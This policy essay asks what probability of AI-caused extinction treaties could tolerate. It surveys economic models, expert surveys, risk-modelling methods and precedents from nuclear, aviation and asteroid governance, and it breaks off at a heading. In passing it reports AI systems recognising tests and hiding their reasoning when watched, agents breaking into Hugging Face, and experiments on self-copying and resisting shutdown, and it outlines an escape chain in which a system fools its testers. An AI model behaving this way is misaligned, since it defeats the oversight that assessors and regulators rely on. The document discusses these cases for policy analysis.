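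How long the planner uses AI depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth as much as the last (logarithmic utility), the planner uses AI for 40 years. People become about 55 times richer if they survive, but the risk of extinction is 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, g/δ would be 5, which is less than the value of a year of life today, so the planner would never use AI in either case.

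A model whose acceptable risk falls from one in three to zero when one input doubles cannot settle what limit a treaty should set, but it does show which beliefs lead to which limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same general method, but its planner accepts a much smaller one-time risk, no more than 0.28%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity and that selfish decision-makers would accept more. Coding errors can also distort the results, as in Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online summary and extension of Jones's article. Its August 2025 correction explains that an error had hidden some cases in which the planner should pause.

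Jones identifies longer life as one benefit that could justify large risks even for a cautious planner. Such a planner may care little about a third car but a great deal about another fifty years of life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on this benefit. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will die without some great medical advance.

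In the simplest version, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × L<sub>1</sub> is greater than L<sub>0</sub>, where p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, L<sub>0</sub> is people's remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and L<sub>1</sub> is their remaining life expectancy with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would give them 1,400, the launch raises life expectancy for any p below 97%. That does not make a 97% risk acceptable, because the calculation ignores the possibility of waiting for safer technology and treats the thousandth year of a life as worth as much as the next one. Bostrom's fuller models allow for both, and still often favour accepting a high risk. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly to the brink of superintelligence and then pause briefly before deploying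 it fully.

### Future people, delay and consent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. When he posted the paper online, he explained that he had originally meant to analyse the question from an impersonal standpoint too, aiming to minimise existential risk, but had left that for future work. The omission matters a great deal. Häggström cites an older estimate by Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If they count equally, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an average loss of 10 billion lives rather than 8,000. Even if each counted for a ten-thousandth as much as a living person, together they would outweigh the present population by more than 100 to 1.

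Such numbers persuade some people that no benefit to the living could justify a measurable risk, and lead others to distrust the method. Häggström is sympathetic to the argument but calls it an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act. He is probably right about the political strategy. But negotiators could not avoid the issue altogether, because the case for accepting a risk of tens of per cent in order to live longer depends on leaving future people out of the calculation.

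The acceptable risk also depends on how much harm delay would do. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, each year of delay is about as bad for people now alive as an extra 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Even then, a five-year delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would be worth it, because 91% of people now alive could expect to benefit instead of 90%. A ten-year delay for the same reduction would not. This estimate assumes that superintelligence would end ageing almost at once, and for everybody. If the treatments took decades to arrive, or reached only half the population, waiting would do much less harm.

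Both calculations leave out whether anyone has the right to take the risk. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. An AI company's gamble has a far larger benefit, but it also puts billions of lives at stake with no reliable estimate of the odds. Unlike the driver, the company has not asked the people it is putting at risk.

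Häggström asks for collective democratic consent to the risk of extinction, through elections in which AI risk is central and voters understand it. He does not require the consent of every person exposed. Medicine lets each patient refuse a treatment, but giving each person on Earth a veto would in effect forbid every large project that affects many people. Nor could anyone meet a standard of zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. His consent requirement therefore concerns who may decide how much risk to accept, and leaves the amount open. Häggström does not disclose his own Faust parameter, but it is well below the risk he thinks companies are running now. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom among others, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

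*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a stricter rule, which is to stop accepting extinction risks now. It argues that if people accept such a risk whenever someone offers a good enough reason, the risks add up until extinction is nearly certain. Häggström similarly points out that if each new model used up the whole of Aaronson's 2%, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

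If the first gamble carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%, so it does not follow that every risk must be zero. A commenter on the post adds that a successful superintelligence might remove the need for further gambles. The post allows exceptions for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction, such as permanent tyranny. The second exception would give a government that feared its rival an easy excuse to take the risk.

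### What people say they would accept

The most direct evidence of public opinion is a survey of 933 Australians, described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). It found that 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which Noetel puts at a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight. It also found that 80% supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI if that would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported delays of 50 years. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

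About 7.5% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, which would reduce the risk by only 4.5 percentage points. Someone who cared only about keeping existing people alive until a superintelligence could cure ageing should reject the delay. Yet four in five Australians accepted it, presumably because they doubt the cure, care about their descendants, or dislike gambling with everyone's lives.

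These answers do not establish a limit, though. Nearly everyone chose a standard measured in tens of millions, yet only half ruled out a 1% risk once the question included large benefits. The questions were also about catastrophe, not extinction. Polls in the United States mostly measure worry. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A government could cite these results to support almost any limit below 1%.

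### Whether bargaining could close the gap

The table shows the risk each figure would permit over ten years if developers used the full allowance. The AI Futures Project's figure is for AI takeover, which does not necessarily mean extinction, and covers only 18 months.

| Basis | Figure | Risk permitted over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant average deaths, extended from dam safety | 1 in 800 billion a year | 1 in 80 billion |
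| Dinosaur-scale asteroid impacts | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 10 million |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million, once | 3 in a million |
| ONR, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aviation figure, for AI that runs non-stop | 1 in a billion an hour | 1 in 11,000 |
| ONR, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aaronson | 2%, once | 2% |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2 | 1% a year for 4.5 years | 4% |
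| Jones, logarithmic utility | 1% a year for 40 years | 10%, rising to 33% |
| AI Futures Project | 1% a month for each of three companies | about 40% |
| Bostrom, simplest break-even | 97%, once | 97% |

Delegations could not sensibly settle on an average of 40% and 1 in 100,000, because nobody has an argument for either the ordinary average, 20%, or the geometric average, 0.2%.

Much of the gap might close without anyone changing their principles, because the higher figures depend on conditions that an agreement would change. The AI Futures Project accepts 40% because it assumes that China won't slow down. In the simple version of Jones's model, the planner cannot make AI safer by waiting. If the United States and China both slowed down and used the time for safety research, people who now defend a risk of tens of per cent could support a far lower one by their own reasoning. Those who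 care only about existing people would still count each year of delay as a loss, and would want the agreement to end once further waiting stopped making AI much safer.

States would also find it easier to agree on a ceiling than on a target. British regulators already separate the two, and the gap between them leaves room for governments that value the benefits of AI differently. The best candidate for the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole world, with a much lower figure as the target. With a higher ceiling, a government would have to tell its citizens that AI companies may expose them to more danger than a nuclear plant may, which would be awkward. For now, the choice between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million would make little practical difference. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least 100 times higher than either figure allows, and assessors cannot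 yet estimate the risk precisely enough to tell the two apart.

The hardest government to persuade would be one that expected to lose the AI race and feared its rival's victory more than extinction. In Buck's account, Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind, but a modern government might not agree. Such a government might sign an agreement that set a low limit on the risk, and privately consider the limit suspended whenever its rival seemed to be ahead.

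An agreement on how much risk to accept could easily look successful even if it failed to set a real limit. States might promise to keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" without saying what level they would refuse, which would let a company argue that 10% was the best it could do. They might also adopt a ceiling and then raise it each time a new model came close. Governments could expose the first problem before signing by asking each delegation to name the probability of extinction at which it would stop its own most advanced company, even if its rival kept going.

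## Estimating the risk closely enough to compare it with a limit

If states adopted a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year, checking whether the world was under it would require an estimate of the risk accurate to within a factor of a few. Published estimates run from less than 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%. The methods that engineers use for reactors have advanced furthest on AI-assisted cyberattacks, which fall far short of extinction. For now, nobody can show whether the world meets such a ceiling.

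### What individuals have said

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is clearer than most because it has both an outcome, everyone's death, and a period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that it isn't based on data. In September 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% in a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks are more compatible than they seem because, as Axios explains, people inside the labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A regulator who compared that 10% with a limit would be treating an expression of uncertainty as a measurement.

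Journalists often list Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, alongside Hubinger and Hinton, but his figures are for a catastrophe that could leave billions of people alive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neither figure comes with a date by which this might happen.

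The extremes are much further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It puts Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, at 46%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September Christiano was warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A "meaningful" risk could be anything from 2% to 40%.

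### Surveys and tournaments

Survey respondents at least answer the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered the plainest version of the question, which asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The question has no end date and combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly risk of extinction.

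It may also have discouraged some people from taking part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined his invitation because so many questions seemed to take the doomers' point of view. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The participants had months and some money to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

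Spread evenly over the 78 years, the superforecasters' figure comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. The experts' figure comes to about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times that ceiling. So two well-informed groups who had heard each other's arguments for months would have disagreed about whether the world was meeting the limit.

The newest panel figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a survey of experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly due to AI, in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI is still a capable assistant that year, and at 1% if it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

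| Who answered | When | Outcome | By | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter above 1% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25–12% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% | Middle 90% 0–70% |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | No date given | 10% | Middle half 1–25% |
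| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% | |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% | |

The spread for 2023 comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The 2024 row comes from Hanania, who concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. The medians aren't good evidence of a rising trend, because the people, the questions and the outcomes all changed from row to row.

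A risk estimate can depend more on the outcome chosen than on the state of the evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, over three rounds in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. That is far above the panel's 1% or less, but the study's definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which one bad cyberattack might cause.

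The choice of respondents can also change the estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard debate, who had chosen to attend, gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from one that researchers had answered with 16.2%. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk before 2050 at 60–80%. Others called it low, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a third group thought people know far too little to estimate it.

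Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This spread is the narrowest of any group's, but probably the least informative. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, so Kauk interprets the answers as repeating what people have published.

### The case against using such numbers

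In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none works for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate the risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these bears on whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

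Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can do this for an asteroid impact that would destroy civilisation, though nobody has seen one. They have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate. No comparable theory connects an AI system's capabilities with the chance that it escapes control. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the tournament's forecasters mostly speculated in their written reasons about how AI might behave, much as anyone else would.

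A forecaster might still earn trust through a good record, which comes from comparing their probabilities with what happened over many events. The Brier score, for example, is the average of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. But extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it did. Suppose one person puts the risk for the coming decade at 10% and another at 0.1%, and everyone survives. Survival had a 90% chance on the first view and a 99.9% chance on the second, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would end the decade 53% confident in the lower one.

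A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much either, because overestimating rare events barely affects the score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is otherwise identical but never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score. Checking whether a risk is under a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires estimates that are accurate well below 1%.

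They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecasts zero and is wrong, which encourages unsure forecasters to guess high. They advise governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

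Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, answers on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet that societies take guesses seriously all the time. Investors can't calculate a company's chance of bankruptcy from how often it has gone bankrupt, so they judge it from the details, and their guess becomes part of the share price. A commenter replied that traders lose money when they are wrong, unlike researchers who estimate extinction. Traders also price thousands of companies, so over time it can become clear who guesses well. Grace is right that a probability needn't come from a frequency to be worth acting on, but extinction estimates lack the feedback that makes market guesses fairly good.

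A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a stronger objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argues, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restrictions would increase the danger. The reader asks why we should prefer policies that help if the risk is negligible over policies that help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to limit other people's freedom must justify their risk estimates. Nuclear regulators instead expect the operator to show that the plant is safe enough. If nobody can estimate the risk, an AI company could proceed under the first rule but not under the second, so a treaty with a numerical limit would have to say which rule applies.

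Another reader noticed that the probability of extinction depends on what people do about it. If someone estimates 1% because they expect governments to step in, that estimate is not evidence that governments don't need to. An assessor would have to estimate the risk of a particular plan, with its safeguards and schedule written down. The 2026 panel did this crudely by separating slow progress from fast progress.

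### Risk models

Engineers estimate the probability of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into parts. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator published the first large study of this kind, on reactors. It used fault trees, which start from the accident and work backwards through the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from a fault such as a burst pipe and work forwards. The analyst multiplies the probabilities when several things must all go wrong, and adds them, as an approximation, when any one would be enough.

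A minimal chain for AI might have five steps:

1. A developer trains a system with a harmful goal.
2. Testers miss it.
3. The system gets out of the developer's control.
4. Nobody regains control.
5. The system kills everyone.

If each of the five steps has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the total is 1 in 100,000. If every guess is three times too low, the true total is about 1 in 400. If every guess is three times too high, it is about 1 in 24 million. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but experts who share an outlook tend to err in the same direction. The total will also be too low if the estimate treats the steps as independent. A system clever enough to fool its testers is more likely to escape and to stay free, so the later steps are far more likely once the second has happened. If steps three to five each had a 9 in 10 chance, the total would be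 about 1 in 140.

The chain covers only the route that somebody thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* identifies this as the main obstacle to borrowing the nuclear method, which assumes that analysts can list the possible failures in advance. General-purpose models work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure.

Two newer approaches try to adapt the method. Malcolm Murray and colleagues write out scenarios, such as one type of attacker going after one type of target, and estimate how often attempts begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm follows. They take a baseline from historical data, then ask experts how much to raise each number given an AI model's score on a test. A simulation draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage. The group has built a set of these risk models for cyberattacks.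 The other approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. These can handle linked steps, but the tables grow quickly (a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries), and the standard form can't represent feedback between attackers and defenders.

Murray's group has also tried using AI models in place of human experts. Given Kauk's results, this substitution could make the ranges look much narrower without adding any evidence.

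By late 2026, the field had working models for some cyber risks but no agreed method. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts do not agree on what that is. A model of extinction risk would now consist almost entirely of guesses, though assessors could at least use it to see which step they disagree about.

### Safety cases

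A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, and a reviewer looks for flaws. For a frontier model, the developer might argue that the model lacks some dangerous ability, that the safeguards would work even if it had the ability, or that monitors would catch a failure of the safeguards.

Each claim needs evidence that testers mostly can't provide yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which over 100 people from 13 countries contributed, concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A model may be able to do worse things than testers find. In one large competition, people found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. Models have also begun to recognise tests. When the evaluation company Apollo Research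 tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked very often that it was probably in a test, so Apollo decided that its results were not reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

A safety case doesn't produce a probability, so a reviewer could reject a bad one but couldn't tell whether a good one puts the risk below 1 in 10,000. Risk models could supply the numbers for a safety case if they had reliable ones.

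### Assessors and the averaging rule

The remaining option is to ask people whose judgement both sides respect. A treaty or law could require every frontier developer to admit several independent assessors, and the average of their estimates would be compared with the limit. The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month for each company would need a procedure like this.

Third parties already do related work. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that development there was moving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but they did not estimate the chance of extinction. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how convincing it was. The article also says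 METR has access only because the company allows it.

Assessors may also decline to estimate the risk. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Any law that required a numerical estimate would have to specify what happens when assessors don't know the risk.

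Suppose they do give numbers. A treaty caps the risk from a developer's next system at 2%, and three assessors put it at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 10) / 3 = 3.7%, which is over the limit. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three estimates, is (0.1 × 1 × 10)<sup>1/3</sup> = 1%, which is under it. So the choice of averaging rule would decide whether the developer could go ahead.

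One reason to prefer the arithmetic mean is that if exactly one of the three estimates is right and nobody knows which, the chance of disaster is 3.7%. The geometric mean makes more sense for three noisy readings from the same instrument, but assessors whose estimates differ a hundredfold probably disagree about how advanced AI would behave. The arithmetic mean is also never lower than the geometric mean, so it errs towards caution.

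Both averages are open to manipulation. Under the arithmetic mean, one assessor who says anything above 6% puts the developer over a 2% limit, whatever the other two think. Under the geometric mean, an optimist who moves from 0.1% to 0.01% cuts the average from 1% to 0.46%, and one who says zero cuts it to zero. A developer who could choose one assessor could therefore get under the limit by finding someone willing to give a very small number. A single extreme answer in either direction has little effect on the median, here 1%, but neither would one assessor's well-founded alarm.

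With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule would not matter, because even the lowest of the three estimates is ten times the limit. The rule matters only when the limit falls within the range of the estimates.

If the procedure stopped working, the estimates would probably show it. They might bunch just under the limit or fall without new evidence, or a company might replace an assessor after a high estimate. The limit could also change. The Singapore document notes that some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after models crossed the old thresholds.

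### Evidence that could arrive before a catastrophe

Assessors who disagree about the risk of extinction may also make different forecasts for the next year, and those forecasts can be checked. Suppose a government thinks there is a 25% chance that a pessimist who puts the risk at 10% is right, and a 75% chance that an optimist who puts it at 0.1% is right. Its overall estimate is about 2.6%. The pessimist sees a 60% chance that another AI system will break out of a developer's test environment within a year, and the optimist sees a 20% chance. If a breakout happens, the government should give the two equal weight, which raises its estimate to about 5%. If none happens, the pessimist's weight falls to about 14% and the estimate to 1.5%, which would be under a 2% limit. This works only if the assessors commit to their forecasts beforehand and the developers report any breakouts.

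Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers forecasts of the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026 that length was 1.5 hours. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected it to reach between three and four hours by the end of the year, but they disagreed about when it would reach eight hours. The median expert expected this in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the public in 2037. We will be able to tell who understands the pace of AI better by seeing when it happens. The expert panel's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid, but somebody could be right about the pace and quite wrong about the danger.

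Counting smaller accidents, as astronomers count small impacts, is a less promising way to estimate the risk. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%, so data will probably accumulate. But most respondents expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and no known law relates their frequency to that of AI takeovers. The records are also poor, because companies publicise successes more readily than failures and databases of software flaws usually don't note whether AI contributed to them.

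Near misses are better evidence if analysts ask how far along the chain each one got. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached the third of the five steps above before people stopped them, though they lacked the harmful goal in the first step. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) reports that the incident substantially increased one AI lab leader's concern about losing control. Researchers are also measuring the component abilities separately, in experiments on whether models copy themselves or resist shutdown. The Singapore document treats these experiments as early evidence, but still describes assessing loss of control as more a matter of prediction than of empirical science.

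With enough incidents and experiments, assessors could replace their guesses about the first three steps with rough frequencies. That might reduce a hundredfold disagreement to perhaps tenfold, which would be enough to enforce a limit of 2% but not one of 1 in 10,000. They would still have to rely on judgement for the last two steps.

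## What states have agreed about risk in other fields

States have made agreements about many deadly dangers but have rarely agreed on how much risk to tolerate. They have usually agreed on a procedure or a quantity and let each government decide what level of risk to accept. Aviation comes closest to being an exception.

| Field | What states agreed on | Number | Who chose it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
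| Nuclear safety (1994) | Principles, national regulators, peer review | None | | Yes, without penalties |
| Air traffic | Risk of collision | 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours in each dimension | The UN's aviation agency | As a condition for flying closer together |
| Trade in food, animals and plants (1995) | Each state's right to choose its own level | None | Each importing state | Yes, on applying the level consistently |
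| Climate (2015) | A limit on warming | Well below 2°C, aiming for 1.5°C | Governments together | The goal is shared, but each state picks its own cuts |
| Asteroids (2017) | When to warn and when to plan | 1% or 10% chance of impact | Astronomers and space agencies | No |

### Treaties that leave the level to each state

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) binds its members but sets no limit on the probability of an accident. Diplomats adopted it eight years after the Chernobyl disaster spread fallout across Europe. Its preamble commits members to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards. Each member must keep its regulator separate from whoever promotes nuclear power, assess a plant's safety before building it, and submit reports for other members to review at least every three years. Even for radiation doses, which scientists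 can measure directly, members only have to enforce their own national limits.

The treaty's duties are weakest where compliance would be most expensive. A member that cannot make an old plant safe should plan to close it, but may consider its energy supply and economy when choosing the date. Members discuss each other's reports in confidence and consult one another if they disagree about what the treaty requires.

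Outside the treaty, an expert group that advises the IAEA has suggested that severe core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years of operation at existing reactors, and once in 100,000 at new ones. No state has to adopt these targets. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that France's threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one, and that the IAEA's standards largely leave such thresholds to national authorities.

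Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), nevertheless told governments before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, in *AI risk thresholds*, that civil nuclear power is among the industries whose risk thresholds "are defined internationally". In 1994 governments left each country to set its own limit, even though they had about 40 years of experience with commercial reactors and an established method for calculating the risk of core damage. A world limit for AI would therefore be a more unusual request than CFG's list suggests.

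Trade law goes further, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health gives each member the right to set its own "appropriate level of protection". A note in the text equates this with the "acceptable level of risk". A member must base its import rules on a risk assessment, restrict trade no more than its chosen level requires, and avoid arbitrary differences in how it treats similar risks.

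Canada used these rules to challenge Australia's ban on imports of uncooked salmon, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges held that Australia could choose its own level of protection, including zero risk, and did not have to express it as a number. Australia still lost, partly because it allowed imports of herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which were at least as likely to bring in disease.

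A similar rule for AI could expose a government that was strict with foreign models and lenient with its own. But the trade rule works because an importing country bears most of the risk it chooses. A state that chose a high "appropriate level" of extinction risk would be choosing it for everybody.

### Aviation's shared number

Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, air traffic controllers used to keep aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically. Cutting the gap to 1,000 feet creates six more cruising levels, so more aircraft can fly at heights where they burn less fuel. It also makes collisions more likely if aircraft stray from their assigned height. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, therefore uses a "target level of safety" of 5 × 10<sup>−9</sup> fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million hours, for each dimension of collision risk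 (vertical, sideways and lengthwise). Each region must periodically compare its vertical collision risk with the target (ICAO 2008).

Many states share this target level of risk, and regional monitoring agencies check whether it is met. Crashes are too rare for the agencies to do this by counting them. If the world's roughly 100,000 daily flights last two hours on average, the target permits about one such accident every three years worldwide, and a region with a tenth of the traffic would need decades of records. The agencies instead measure how accurately aircraft hold their height, record large deviations, and calculate how often two aircraft would collide. Height errors are common enough to measure, and geometry connects them to collisions, but estimates of AI risk lack both advantages.

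The target has had practical consequences. According to ICAO, a regional meeting in 2009 heard that traffic over the Western Pacific and South China Sea was "now satisfying" the target, which implies that it had not done so before. European states use a second figure, 1.55 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per flight hour, for accidents to which air traffic management contributes directly. *Quantitative Safety Levels* gives one argument for such figures, that they stop states from interpreting words like "rare" differently. But specialists have still found it surprisingly hard to say which accidents air traffic management causes.

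States accepted the aviation risk target partly because a region that meets it can handle more traffic, and aircraft that cross many borders need compatible rules anyway. The risk was also modest and familiar, in a system that had been running for decades.

### A probability that triggers a warning

Two international groups share numbers for a danger that could, at its worst, cause extinction. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space institutions, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies. In February 2017 they agreed on three criteria:

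- IAWN warns governments of any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.
- Preparations on the ground should begin if an object wider than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.
- SMPAG starts to plan possible space missions if an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

*Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017), from IAWN and SMPAG, describes the 1% figure as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. The groups also wanted a probability that ordinary people and governments could understand.

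The first asteroid to meet the warning criterion was 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile reported on 27 December 2024. Three centres, one run by NASA and another by the European Space Agency, independently calculated its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Once all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%, the network notified the UN. IAWN's *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025), dated 29 January, put the chance at 1.3% and the width at 40 to 90 metres, enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. SMPAG met two days later and decided that it was too early to act.

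The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% five days later. Such a rise and fall is normal, because as astronomers narrow the strip of space through which an asteroid might pass, Earth fills a growing share of the strip until the strip no longer includes Earth. Farnocchia (2026) notes in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope a year later ruled out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

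The procedure worked, but it did not show whether governments would tolerate a 1% risk, because 1% is only the level at which people are obliged to talk. The figure was also easy to agree on, since no state profits from asteroids or has to give anything up.

States could copy this for AI by promising to notify each other and meet whenever assessors put the risk from a planned system above an agreed figure. That would be much easier to negotiate than a limit on the risk itself. It would be harder to apply to AI, though, because the three orbit centres worked from the same observations and laws of motion. Three AI assessors might differ a hundredfold, and they would have no equivalent of further telescope observations to settle the matter within a month.

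### A temperature without a probability

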